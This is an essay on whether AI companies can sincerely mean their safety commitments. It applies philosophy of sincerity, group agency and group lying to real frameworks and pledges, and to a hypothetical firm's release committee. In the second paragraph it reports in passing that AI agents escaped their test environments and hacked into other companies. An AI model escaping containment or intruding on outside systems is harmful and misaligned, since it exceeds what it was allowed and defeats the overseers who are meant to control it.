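# Can an organisation sincerely hold safety commitments, and what does sincerity require of it?

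## What is a safety commitment, and what is it to mean one?

A safety commitment is any public undertaking an organisation makes about safety. The companies that build the most capable AI models have made many since 2023. Some are in safety frameworks, long documents in which a company says which dangers it will test its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Others are short pledges that several companies sign together. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* lists its four voluntary commitments: monitor models during training and deployment, put an internal team in charge of those controls, have an outside party assess them, and send both sets of reports to an independent committee of the board. More pledges followed in Britain, where LaCasse's *UK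 secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories of ten "Dumfries House Principles".

People ask whether the companies mean what all these documents say. After a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked into other companies, Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, asked why anyone would think such voluntary protections were sufficient. One worry is that the measures might not work even if the companies carry them out. Another is that the companies might not carry them out once doing so goes against their interests. Sincerity bears mostly on the second worry. It is fairly clear what it is for a person to mean a promise, though even that case has some difficulties. It is much less clear whether a company,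 as distinct from the people in it, can mean anything.

### What a framework contains

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the twelve safety frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, provide for some kind of oversight, and allow the company to update the text. Nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new protections. Nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development.

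One threshold in Anthropic's framework of that time, for example, was the ability to help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If a model crossed a threshold before the required safeguards were ready, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" could approve stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance. Failing that, the company undertook to replace the model with a weaker one. Naver gives the decision to its board or the board's risk committee, and Cohere gives it to its chief scientist.

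In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The framework required stronger safeguards for such a model. Two weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was redrafting the framework.

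### One pledge, taken apart

Firm F, a hypothetical company, builds AI models and has published a safety framework. Its central pledge is not to release a model that scores above a stated danger threshold until stated safeguards work.

The *end* of the commitment is its purpose, which for Firm F is to keep its models from causing mass harm. The *prescribed steps* are what the firm says it will do: test every model before release, hold back any model that scores above the threshold, and build and test the listed safeguards. The *conditions* determine when those steps apply and when they stop applying. Firm F can release a model below the threshold immediately, and one above it when its safeguards work. The *revision clause* lets Firm F's board amend the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons.

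Following the steps of a commitment does not always serve its end. Suppose Firm F learns that the safeguards on its list do little, and that one not on the list does much more. Keeping to the steps and serving the end now require different safeguards. Or suppose the danger test is out of date, so that a model that could help a terrorist scores well below the threshold. Firm F can then follow every step and release the model, yet fail to achieve the end.

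The wording of a commitment also leaves a good deal to judgement, since somebody has to decide what it means for a safeguard to "work". The same is true of real frameworks. The version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared ruled out deploying a model above its "High" threshold until the company had "sufficiently" minimised the risks, and OpenAI itself judged what was sufficient.

The revision clause makes it awkward to treat the pledge as a promise. A friend who promises to help you move house, unless he decides to amend the promise, has not promised very much. But a framework that nobody could amend would tie a company to its early guesses about a changing technology, so all twelve companies understandably kept a way out. The wording allows Firm F's board to replace a useless safeguard with a better one, or to drop the pledge as soon as it becomes a burden.

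### Belief for assertions, intention for promises

Most philosophers start from John Searle's 1969 account. As *Straight talk* (Eriksson 2009) describes it, each kind of speech act expresses a state of mind, and the act is sincere if the speaker is in that state. An assertion expresses a belief, while a promise, vow or pledge to do something expresses an intention to do it. Philosophers call the required state of mind the sincerity condition. So when Firm F writes that its safeguards stopped every attack its testers tried, the statement is sincere if Firm F believes it. When it writes that it will not release a dangerous model, the pledge is sincere if Firm F intends not to release one.

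Which of the two conditions applies depends on the wording, and the wording of real commitments is slippery. The White House accord says that the companies "believe each company should implement" the controls. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a writer whose team negotiated binding agreements for the American committee that screens foreign investment, points out that "will" appears only at the end of the accord, where the companies undertake to meet regularly about standards. On Searle's account, a company that believed firms should have such controls but had no intention of installing any could sign that statement of belief sincerely. The late 2025 version of xAI's framework commits the company to even less. It says that xAI "may" temporarily shut down a system that would materially raise the likelihood of a catastrophe.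 That expresses no intention to shut anything down, so it is hard to see what would make it insincere.

A pledge to the world at large may not be a promise. Liberman (2015), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, holds that a promiser owes the promised act to a particular person, and a framework on a website has no obvious addressee. This matters little for sincerity, because Searle puts pledges and vows alongside promises as expressions of intention. Liberman also sets a stricter condition, that a promise expresses a *serious* intention, or resolution, which the speaker will stick to even without feeling like it when the time comes. For Firm F, that time comes when a finished model is above the threshold and a competitor is about to release its own. If the firm's intention would not last through that day, it is not the intention that the pledge led people to expect.

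### Where the standard account runs into trouble

Eriksson describes Michael, who wrongly believes that he likes cherries. Asked what he likes, he says "Cherries, yummy". He lacks the liking his words express, so he is not sincere on Searle's account. Yet he is doing his best to present himself as he is, and most of us would hesitate to call him insincere. Sara is the reverse case. She thinks she dislikes vanilla ice-cream but likes it without knowing. To get past the guards of an ice-cream factory whose production she wants to stop, she tells them how much she likes vanilla. Her words match her actual state of mind, so she is sincere on the standard account, although she meant to deceive. Firm F could be in Sara's position if its directors regard the pledge as advertising, but the release rules they once signed would in fact prevent the release of a dangerous model. Whether the firm is then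 sincere in Searle's sense depends on whether rules can amount to an intention.

A defender of the standard account can dig in, as Eriksson admits, and say that Michael is insincere by accident and that Sara is a sincere schemer. Eriksson's own conclusion is that people have different intuitions about these cases because there are several conceptions of sincerity about, and he describes four:

- *Showing* is the standard account: the speaker has the state of mind that the words express.
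- *Spontaneity* is a lack of inhibition in speech, an idea that Eriksson takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams.
- *Presenting oneself as one takes oneself to be* requires that the speaker believes he has the state of mind that he believes his words express. Michael passes and Sara fails.
- *Communicative virtue* adds to this that the speaker wants the hearer to learn of that state of mind from what he says, does not want the hearer to credit him with states he thinks he lacks, and has good grounds for thinking he has the state he expresses.

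Spontaneity is not much use for judging a company's sincerity, since a safety framework goes through several drafts and a legal review. The extra demands of communicative virtue are more useful. One is not to create false impressions, which comes from an old story about St Athanasius. His persecutors rowed towards him on a river and asked where Athanasius was. He said "Not far away" and rowed on. This was true, but he meant them to conclude that he was somebody else. Firm F does the same if it announces that none of its models has ever scored above the threshold when it has not yet run the test.

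The demand for good grounds comes from the example of David, who has repeatedly promised his wife that he will stop being unfaithful and has broken the promise each time. When he promises once more, he believes he intends to keep his word. Eriksson doubts that this is enough, because David ought to know by now that he is likely to fail. His promise looks better if he has just come back from treatment. If Firm F had dropped its pledge at each of its last three releases, it would be in a similar position. It would need some equivalent of treatment, such as a change in who signs off a release, before a fourth pledge counted as sincere. But making good grounds a condition of sincerity creates a problem. David needs much the same grounds to promise sincerely as his wife would need to believe him, so the distinction between meaning a promise and being likely to keep it starts to blur.

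In *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, Chan and Kahane (2011) argue that the simple belief account of sincerity and four proposed replacements all face counterexamples. They discuss only assertion. On one of the four replacements, a speaker is insincere if he does not believe that he believes what he asserts, which is close to the conception on which Michael was sincere.

This need not prevent an inquiry into companies. Eriksson thinks the conceptions serve different purposes, and that the demanding one suits praise and blame. Someone who accuses Firm F of bad faith is blaming it, and can fairly complain of misleading truths and groundless assurances. But someone deciding whether to rely on the pledge is asking a simpler question, whether the firm intends to keep it. Searle's condition is the right place to start for that purpose.

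### Four things that sincerity is not

Truth is the easiest to keep separate from sincerity. If Firm F believes and reports that its safeguards stopped every attack, but a tester has misfiled the one that got through, the report is sincere but false.

People more often mistake keeping a pledge for having meant it. If Firm F pledges with no intention of holding any model back, but never manages to build one that reaches the threshold, it keeps its pledge without having meant it. Firm F could also mean the pledge but break it by mistake, by misreading a test score and releasing a dangerous model. Even a deliberate breach doesn't prove that a promise was insincere. In one of Liberman's examples, a person who has promised to meet a friend for drinks drives an injured cyclist to hospital instead. That person has a good excuse for breaking the promise, but still owes the friend an explanation.

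Credibility is how much reason others have to expect that a commitment will be kept. If Firm F opened six months ago, it may mean every word of its pledge but have no record that would give a stranger reason to believe it. If a regulator can block its releases, its pledge is credible even if the firm would break it given the chance. Freese (2026), in *A Safety Promise Is Not a Safety Mechanism*, objects that an AI company typically defines the threshold, judges whether a model has crossed it, bears the cost of stopping and then makes the decision. She writes that a promise to stop differs from somebody else's power to stop you. Her objection concerns credibility and control, and it would stand even if every company were entirely sincere.

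Finally, a company can mean its pledge and keep it, yet be mistaken about what makes the world safer, so showing that a pledge does no good does not by itself show that the company is insincere. Firm F might hold back its model and lose its customers to a more careless rival, causing more harm than a release would have. Carlsmith's *On sincerity* uses the word more broadly than Searle does, to mean actually trying to do what one has most reason to do, but still warns that a person can get everything else right and choose the wrong actions.

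### Why outsiders care whether a company means it

Sincerity matters more because most people with a stake in Firm F's decisions cannot watch it make them. That may change slightly, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety. But everyone else has to judge from what a company publishes and what it is seen to do, and the published text leaves hard cases open, such as how good a safeguard has to be before it "works" or what would be a good enough reason to use the revision clause. A company will tend to settle such cases in favour of the commitment's end if it holds that end, and in favour of the release if it does not. Someone who knew whether Firm F holds that end would therefore know something about its conduct that they could not learn from reading the framework.

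Laws may well be needed, but they don't make a company's sincerity irrelevant. Ben Buchanan, who helped write an earlier set of White House pledges in 2023, told Sanger that the drafters knew even then that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough. California's Senate Bill 53 goes further by requiring large AI developers to publish a framework and comply with it. But the developer still writes the framework, and so chooses much of what it will have to comply with. Outsiders still have to trust the company when it decides what to put in the framework.

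It is harder to say what they are trusting. Michael, Sara and David each have one mind, so the only question was what had to be in it. Firm F has a board that adopted the pledge, a lawyer who drafted it and some engineers who have never read it. It is not obvious which of them must have the intention, or whether the firm could have an intention of its own.

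## Can an organisation have intentions and values of its own?

The simplest answer is that an organisation cannot have intentions or values of its own. On this view, Firm F's directors, lawyer and engineers have minds, and "Firm F intends to hold back dangerous models" is loose talk about some of them. The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin spoke of groups as agents only "for the sake of brevity of discussion". The philosopher Anthony Quinton called such talk "plainly metaphorical", an indirect way of ascribing a state of mind to a group's members. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, cites both and defends a more elaborate version of their view.

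In practice, it is hard to avoid talking about groups. *Group Agency, Constitutivism and Responsibility* (Altner, 2022) begins with Samsung's recall of the Galaxy Note 7 a few weeks after its launch. A chief executive, Gregory Lee, signed a letter in three American newspapers saying that "we" had fallen short of a promise about safety and quality, and were truly sorry. Lee may have had no part in designing the phone, he was not going to fix it himself, and the people who sued did not sue him. His own regret, if he felt any, would have meant little unless it changed what Samsung did.

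A sceptic can call the letter a trick for moving blame away from individuals. Another, such as the philosopher Kirk Ludwig, would try to replace "Samsung" with a long description of individuals and the agreements between them. Others accept that a company can respond to reasons but deny that it has feelings or consciousness. Rozeboom's *Corporate Moral Credit* treats this lack as a serious objection to giving companies moral credit. Whatever the objection means for sincerity, it does not rule out corporate intentions, because something without feelings could still have settled plans.

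### Posts, rules and joint commitments

Peter French's *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) locates a company's intentions in its "internal decision structure". This consists of an organisation chart, which sets out the company's posts and who answers to whom, and a set of rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. Under these rules, the right people must have made the decision in the right way, and it must fit the company's basic policies. Suppose one of Firm F's directors votes to hold back a model because she dislikes the head of the team that built it, and another votes the same way because he wants a quiet summer. If the vote follows the firm's rules and carries out its policy on dangerous models, then on French's account the firm has held back the model intentionally and for the reason in its policy, even though neither director had that reason.

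French concluded that companies are real persons without bodies, and that they can bear moral responsibility. This is a strong conclusion to base on an organisation chart. Critics objected that decisions in actual companies often do not follow the chart. Firm F's chief executive, for example, might decide on releases over the phone and leave a committee to record the decision. French's idea survives this objection if it concerns the rules people actually follow, written or not. But then an outsider cannot infer the firm's intentions from its published framework.

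Margaret Gilbert starts from smaller groups. Several people form a joint commitment when they each openly show that they are ready to commit themselves together to doing something or upholding a view as a body. After that, none of them can withdraw alone, and each may rebuke another who goes against the commitment. A board can commit itself in this way to the judgement that a model is dangerous, even if some directors privately doubt it. Gilbert calls the people involved a plural subject, though she denies that they form a new being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* suggest reading her claim as one about the special obligations and rights the participants have towards each other.

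This fits Firm F's board fairly well but the whole company less well, because engineers who have never read the pledge have not openly committed themselves to anything with anyone. If the directors all retire, it is also unclear what happens to a commitment they made with each other.

### A committee whose majority contradicts itself

Christian List and Philip Pettit make the best-known case that some groups are agents. They take an agent to be anything that has beliefs about how things are, desires about how they should be, and the capacity to act on those desires in light of those beliefs. They also accept a rule, which Moen takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that we should attribute no more mind to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. So they have to show that we can't understand a group's behaviour through its members' minds alone.

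Their argument relies on a voting problem that Pettit calls the discursive dilemma. Suppose Firm F has a committee of three decide whether to release its models. The committee must withhold a model if the model is over the danger threshold (p) and its safeguards are inadequate (q), and may release it otherwise. All three members accept this rule but disagree about the facts.

| | Over the threshold (p)? | Safeguards inadequate (q)? | Hold the model? |
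|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. B, for instance, thinks that the model is dangerous but that the safeguards are adequate. Yet two of the three accept p, two accept q, and two reject the conclusion that follows from p and q. If the firm adopted the committee's majority view on each question, it would hold that the model is over the threshold, that its safeguards are inadequate, that any such model must not be released, and that this one may be released.

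The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises, p and q. Both pass, which commits the firm to holding the model, although only A wanted that. Or the committee can vote only on the conclusion, and the firm releases the model. The firm must then deny that p and q are both true without being able to say which is false, which makes its decision awkward to explain. Moen grants that voting on the premises may be better for deciding for good reasons, and that voting on the conclusion is quicker.

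A cleverer voting rule would not solve the problem. As Moen explains, List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can meet three modest conditions and always yield a complete and consistent set of answers. The procedure must work for any consistent set of opinions the members may have, give every member's opinion equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, by the votes on that question alone. Voting on the premises violates the last condition, because the votes on p and q decide whether to hold the model.

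A firm can even be committed to a conclusion that all its members reject. This can happen if there is a third condition, r, that the firm could not withdraw the model once it was released, and the committee has to hold the model back only if all three conditions are met. A accepts p and q, B accepts p and r, and C accepts q and r. Each condition passes by two votes to one, so voting on the premises commits the firm to holding the model back. But each member rejects one of the conditions, so all three think the firm may release it.

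A company's stance can therefore differ from what most, or even all, of its decision-makers think. "Firm F has decided to hold the model" cannot just be shorthand for "most of the committee think it should", so the simplest version of Quinton's translation fails. This does not show that the company has a mind of its own. Three people voted under a rule somebody had chosen earlier, and a spreadsheet could do the rest. List and Pettit describe the group as reflecting on its members' judgements to make its own consistent, but this procedure only involves counting votes. If the members instead talk the problem through until they reach a consistent position, they do reflect, but as Moen points out, the reflection takes place in their heads.

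### Pettit's reply to the fiction view

Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three ways of treating group agents as unreal. The first, held by Austin and Quinton, is that talk of group agents is metaphorical. The second goes back to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a group can speak only through a person or body that represents it, and that an assembly's voice is the voice of its majority. The third is that groups are agents only in a convenient model, as when scholars of international relations write that a country wants to cut its defence budget and believes that its neighbour will do the same.

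Pettit accepts that some talk of what groups want is metaphor, such as talk of what the bond market wants. But the discursive dilemma is a serious problem for Hobbes's view that a spokesman can speak for a group by voicing its majority opinions. If one majority accepts p, another accepts q, and another rejects p and q together, the spokesman would contradict himself. To answer the view that group agency is only a convenient model, Pettit uses Dennett's claim that a system is an agent if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as one. List and Pettit add an analogy with the brain. Nobody explains why a woman took an umbrella by listing the states of her neurons, and she might have taken it with her neurons in many other states. Likewise, a company might hold back dangerous models under many different distributions of opinion among its staff.

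Moen replies that committee members, unlike neurons, can act strategically. Suppose B mainly wants the model released. When the committee votes on the premises, he can vote that the model is below the threshold, though he thinks it is above. Then p fails and the firm releases the model. C could get the same result by voting that the safeguards are adequate. If B and C both vote honestly, knowing that the firm will then hold the model, Moen infers that they care more about the findings than about the release. The chair can also get a release by putting only the final question to the vote, or a hold by putting the two premises to the vote. Virtually every procedure short of dictatorship can be manipulated in such ways. Moen concludes that individuals control the result and that a group mind explains nothing.

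One of his examples should worry anyone who relies on a safety committee. In a version adapted to Firm F, every member believes that the model is over the threshold, but two of them want to release it. Unsure how the vote on safeguards will go, those two vote that the model is below the threshold, and the firm ends up with an official judgement that no member believes. Anyone who treated the firm as a single mind would be baffled that it reached this judgement with the evidence in front of it, because the explanation lies in what two members wanted.

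This is a good argument against the idea that a voting rule thinks, but it does not show that the rule has no effect. Moen holds that the members' preferences settle the result whichever procedure they use, but in his cases B and C have the same kind of preference. Suppose instead that B cares only about the release, while C cares most that the company should find its safeguards inadequate. If they vote on the premises, B denies that the model is over the threshold, and it is released. If they vote only on whether to hold the model, C votes to hold, because that is the only way to commit the firm to her view of the safeguards, and the model is held. The same people with the same preferences get a different result under each rule. Moen can answer that the rule is only part of the circumstances in which people choose, which is how he describes procedures. Still, a full explanation of what Firm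 F did has to mention a rule that perhaps none of its present members chose.

So Pettit's reply works against the metaphor and the spokesman, but less well against the convenient model. We can usually interpret a company as an agent, but that helps little if the interpretation fails when its members have most at stake. Moen notes that List himself now treats successful interpretation as only a good indication of agency. How reliable it is seems to depend on the company. If committee members answer the question in front of them because that is their job, the firm's finding about a threshold follows the evidence, and other people in the same posts would probably have reached much the same one. But if they vote to get the release they want, the minutes record a finding without the firm having formed a judgement of its own.

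Questions about sincerity also remain under the fiction view. Moen allows that a group may behave predictably enough to make commitments, and in another paper does not deny that it may be right to hold groups responsible for what they do. Someone who thinks Firm F is a fiction can still ask whether the people who run it, working under its rules, would hold back a dangerous model.

### Intentions that come out of rules

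Michael Bratman explains shared intention without requiring a group mind. His earlier work dealt with small joint activities, such as singing a duet or moving a piano upstairs, in which each person intends that they do it together and their plans are compatible. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a discussion of that work, describes such shared intentions as planning structures that guide action and deliberation and ought to stay consistent and stable. Companies do not fit this model well. A company's policy can outlive everyone who adopted it, most of the staff never meet, and some do not share the aim or even know what it is.

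Bratman (2021), in *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, extends his account from the duet to the company in stages. People can share a policy of following some rule and criticise those who break it, which is roughly what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took a social rule to be. Some of these rules are procedural and give certain people the authority to settle certain questions. The institution's intentions are the outputs of these procedures. If the accepted procedure at Firm F yields "hold the model", the firm intends to hold it, whether or not its members share a matching intention. On this view the release committee is not very mysterious, because people at the firm treat its votes on the premises as settling the matter.

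Bratman also thinks that an institution can act as a person would while having far fewer attitudes. Brown (2025), in *Bratman on institutional agency*, describes Bratman's example of a medical supply company that intends to send supplies to a certain country. Some of its people want to reduce suffering, while others want to keep promises to donors, meet legal requirements or support the local government. The company itself need not take a stand on why it is sending the supplies. Roth's (2023) review of Bratman's book *Shared and Institutional Agency* describes such an intention as decoupled from reasons. *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023) offers a similar reading, on which institutions are real wholes made of individualistic parts but form only a limited range of mental states.

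That may be enough for a simple promise. If Firm F's procedures direct it to hold back any model over the threshold, it has the intention that its pledge expresses, whatever its reasons. But it is not enough when following the commitment's steps no longer achieves its purpose. If Firm F learns that its listed safeguards do little, intending only to follow the list gives it no reason to change the list. To have such a reason, it must also aim to prevent mass harm.

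Bratman suggests that the result of a procedure can include the aim. The medical company might resolve to send supplies *in order to* reduce suffering, and its activity would then have to respond to that aim. Brown argues that this is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting for a reason. In one of her cases, two companies adopt the same green policy, and neither has a rule that states why. One has always put profit first, while the other has a record of accepting lower returns for environmental goals. Plausibly, only the second adopts the policy for the right reason. In her other case, a profit-driven oil company resolves to reduce activity in a river delta in order to safeguard the birds, because this appeals to customers and investors. It makes sure that the birds benefit, since the investors may check. Its resolution includes the aim of safeguarding the birds and its activity responds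 to that aim, but the company is motivated only by profit.

Brown also objects that Bratman's account of institutional belief does not explain what an institution's evidence is. On that account, an institution may accept a claim for reasons such as profit, but it believes the claim only if its acceptance is closely tied to the evidence. An institution's evidence cannot be whatever its procedures take in, because an oil company's procedures could shut out well-attested facts about climate change and let in fringe views. It also cannot be whatever any member knows. If a university department has excellent systems for complaints, but only the two people involved know about a case of sexual harassment there, it seems wrong to say that the department has evidence of the harassment and has done nothing.

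Brown concludes that institutions must be agents in a more robust sense than Bratman allows. The problem about evidence is real, but her example of the green companies suggests a smaller change to Bratman's theory, because the companies differ in their records of other decisions. An organisation's values might then lie in how its procedures weigh an aim across many decisions, including some in which the aim is expensive, and no single resolution would reveal them. This goes beyond Bratman's official theory but still requires only people and the rules they follow.

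### A mind that outlasts its members

In *A Theory of Organizational Purpose*, Morrison and Mota approach the question from the study of business and focus mainly on intentions that last. They imagine someone who wants to build an airport that will take forty years. An investor may like the plan but doubt that one person will live long enough to finish it, or could manage such a complicated project. A supplier will not arrange for thousands of tons of cement based on that person's intention alone. An organisation can keep the intention going for forty years. Morrison and Mota call an organisation's long-lived beliefs and intentions its corporate mind, and claim that the purpose of any organisation is to sustain one.

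To have intentions and values of its own, an ideal organisation needs people with the authority to act for it, property, the ability to make contracts, a way of deliberating, and "conversability", which is the ability to state what it believes and intends and to answer questions about it. Its beliefs and intentions are partly in manuals and policies and partly in habits and culture, so the theory covers unwritten practices too. The people who act for the organisation need not agree with it. For example, a doctor who disagrees with her hospital's view of birth control is supposed to act on the hospital's view at work.

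Morrison and Mota deny that List and Pettit's results about voting can fully explain such a mind. A company does not have to work out its intentions again whenever its members change their opinions. Members may have no opinion on a question until it comes up. Contradictions can also remain in a company's policies for some time if different people use different parts of them. This seems right about Firm F, whose three committee members apply a rule that may have been made before any of them took the job.

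But the airport argument does not show that any company has lasting intentions, only that investors and suppliers would find it useful if companies did. Morrison and Mota describe an ideal type, and they accept that not every organisation lives up to it. They also hold that a book is about something only because people interpret the marks on its pages, and the same is presumably true of a policy manual. In that case the corporate mind gets its content from human minds, and Moen could accept much of the theory while refusing to use the word "mind".

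Morrison and Mota would say that a young company has no corporate mind while its founders are still deciding what it is for, or while a charismatic leader drives everything. It acquires one as people write policies down, settle into standard ways of working, or reach a shared idea of their goals through discussion. This also helps with a puzzle about Pettit's theory that Townsend (2013) raises in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*. A set of people is supposed to become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how they could take that step unless they were already an agent. Firm F's founders, however, could have adopted some rules as individuals. If later staff treat those rules as binding, the firm has its own procedures without a group agent having set them up.

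### The minimum for institutional sincerity

The claim that Firm F itself means its pledge requires the firm to have stable procedures for forming, keeping and acting on aims, but it does not require proof that the firm has a mind.

To form an aim, the firm needs a recognised way of deciding, so that there is a fact about what it has adopted, distinct from its directors' individual opinions. It retains the aim if the aim outlasts those directors and only a further decision can remove it. The firm can still have a revision clause, but it retains very little if every new chief executive starts again from nothing. To act on the aim, it needs people who carry out its decisions and have the authority and money to do so. If the sales department can ship a model that the committee has voted to hold back, it is hard to say that the firm intends to hold it back.

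One of Altner's two doubts about whether such aims would be the organisation's own is that companies are partly tools. People set them up for a purpose, and redesign them or split them up if they stop serving it. But many people get their aims from their parents or employers, and the aims are still theirs. The origin of Firm F's aim matters less than whether its owners can replace it whenever they like. If they can, the firm does not really retain it.

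Altner's other doubt is about rogue members who hijack a group for their own ends. He argues that List and Pettit cannot distinguish this from a group's acting for itself, and the same problem faces any view on which a company's intentions are whatever its procedures produce. An executive who wants a bonus might get a release through Firm F's committee without breaking any rules. The procedures therefore have to constrain the people who operate them, for instance by making it difficult to misreport a test result, and companies will differ in how far theirs do. In the extreme case, a firm's founder can overrule the committee at will. Moen treats a group under a dictator as the clearest case in which the group's attitudes are just one person's. If such a firm publishes a safety framework, the only relevant intention is the founder's.

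## Whose state of mind makes an organisation's statement insincere?

Suppose Firm F's framework includes the sentence "We test every model for dangerous abilities before release". The sentence is false, because the firm released two small models untested last year. The testing team knows this and has a record of it, but the policy officer who wrote the sentence and the directors who approved it do not know. Whether Firm F has lied or made a mistake depends on whose knowledge counts as the firm's.

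Courts have their own rules for deciding whose state of mind counts. Philosophers have mostly started from the definition of a lie told by one person and applied it to a group. They then have to explain how a group can say or believe something, and belief is much harder to explain.

### How a company says something

Two scientists who write an article together, or demonstrators who shout a slogan in unison, speak as a group because they all take part. Companies usually speak through somebody else. In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig calls the party making the claim the principal and the person who speaks for it the proxy. When Barack Obama denied through his spokesman, Kevin Lewis, that he had ever ordered surveillance of an American citizen, Obama was the principal and Lewis the proxy.

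Published texts fit the same pattern. In *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, Marsili (2023) borrows three roles from the sociologist Erving Goffman. The animator produces the words, the author chooses them, and the principal is responsible for them. For Firm F's framework, the animator is whoever put it on the website, the authors are the policy officer and a lawyer, and the principal is Firm F.

On the best-known account of group assertion, by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, a company asserts something through a spokesperson if she reasonably intends to convey it, has authority to convey information on that subject, and speaks by virtue of that authority. The spokesperson does not have to read from a script. If a journalist asks about a danger that nobody at Firm F has considered, and the spokesperson replies that the firm's models cannot cause it, the firm has made a claim on which nobody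 else there has a view.

Hormio (2022), in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint*, explains Lackey's distinction between rogue and bad spokespeople. A *rogue* spokesperson either lacks the authority to speak for the company or isn't speaking on that authority, so the company has asserted nothing. A *bad* spokesperson has the authority but is incompetent or negligent. In that case the company has made the assertion even if every member objects, and can only retract it. Lackey accepts this result and advises groups to choose their representatives carefully.

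Marsili objects that subject matter is only one of many limits on a spokesperson's authority. A company may let its lawyer speak for it only at weekends, or only if she contradicts nothing it has already announced. A more serious objection is that Lackey's account turns everything a company means to convey into an assertion. In one of Marsili's examples, a company called Nicotella finds that the battery of its new e-cigarette can explode. The board hides the evidence and tells the marketing staff to claim only that the smoke is safe, which is true. Nicotella wants customers to conclude that the whole device is safe. On Lackey's account, it has asserted that the device is safe and so has lied, whereas Marsili thinks it has misled people without lying.

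On Marsili's own account, for a group to assert a claim, an authorised spokesperson must state it explicitly, present it as true, and commit the group to it. The group then owes reasons if anyone challenges the claim, and can expect criticism if it turns out to be false. This is probably the better account of assertion, but sincerity can require more than not lying. Nicotella's board misled without lying, much as St Athanasius did on the river. Firm F would do the same if it left the attacks it expected to succeed off its list, then truthfully reported that its safeguards had stopped every attack on the list. It would not have lied in Marsili's sense, but it would fail Eriksson's most demanding conception of sincerity.

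### What the company believes

Applying the usual definition of lying to groups gives what Marsili calls the group lie schema. A group lies to someone if it asserts a claim, believes the claim is false, and intends to deceive that person about it. Whether Firm F lied then depends on the theory of group belief. The table shows whether, under four such theories, Firm F believes its sentence about testing is false in two versions of the case. In one, the directors know nothing of the untested models. In the other, they know and approve the sentence anyway. In both, most of the staff have never thought about the matter.

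| Firm F believes whatever ... | Directors do not know | Directors know |
|---|---|---|
| most of its staff believe | No | No |
| its directors believe | No | Yes |
| its directors openly agree to treat as its view | No | No |
| its own records and procedures establish | Yes | Yes |

Many philosophers judge an organisation's sincerity only by the state of mind of its *operative members*, the people with authority to decide on the matter in question. They don't go by what most of the staff think, because most employees of a large company have no opinion on most of what it publishes.

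The theory about open agreement, known as joint acceptance, is close to Gilbert's idea of a joint commitment. Lackey describes the case for it in *Group belief*, a short essay from Oxford University Press. In the essay's example, a philosophy department with one graduate place left agrees that Jane Smith is the most qualified candidate. None of its members believes this; each thinks she is the candidate the administration is most likely to approve. Yet the department argues for her in meetings and tries hard to recruit her, so it seems natural to say that the department believes she is the most qualified.

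Lackey objects with a slightly fictionalised story about the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe the evidence that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept as the company's official position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor harmful, and they advertise and defend it. If joint acceptance is enough for group belief, the company now believes its advertisements and is not lying. Lackey thinks this refutes the theory, because an account of group belief should distinguish a company stating its belief from a company lying. A review of her book *The Epistemology of Groups* agrees that joint acceptance makes group belief too voluntary, so groups can too easily escape the charge of lying.

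Lackey makes the same argument against a theory based on procedures like those of Firm F's release committee. *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021) sets out this premise-based theory, on which a group believes a conclusion if most operative members believe each premise and all of them know that the conclusion is true exactly when every premise is. In one version of the committee's vote, each of three conditions for holding a model back won a majority, although all three members thought the firm could release the model. On the premise-based theory, Firm F believes that it must hold the model back. If its spokesman announces that the firm's rules allow the release, he states something the firm believes to be false, but it would be odd to call his statement a lie when the whole committee agrees with him.

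Lackey's own theory ties the group more closely to its members. A group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and their combined grounds for believing it are not substantively incoherent. On this theory, because Philip Morris's directors believe that smoking is dangerous, the company believes it too, and its advertisements are lies. Lackey also loosens the third condition of the schema, requiring only that the group intend to be *deceptive*, which includes concealing information.

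Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, argues that Lackey's cases are not decisive. Hyska (2023), in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, argues that Lackey's full account may give groups another way to evade the charge of lying. For example, if Firm F's directors are the operative members, they could protect the firm from the charge by never asking the testers anything.

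### Lies without deception, and claims that might be true

Marsili argues that an organisation can lie without intending to deceive anyone. The argument uses an imagined sequel to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which everyone already has proof that the board ordered the device that cheated the tests. The company's lawyers find that nobody can be convicted as long as the company keeps denying that the board knew. It issues the denials, expecting nobody to believe them, but most of us would still call them lies.

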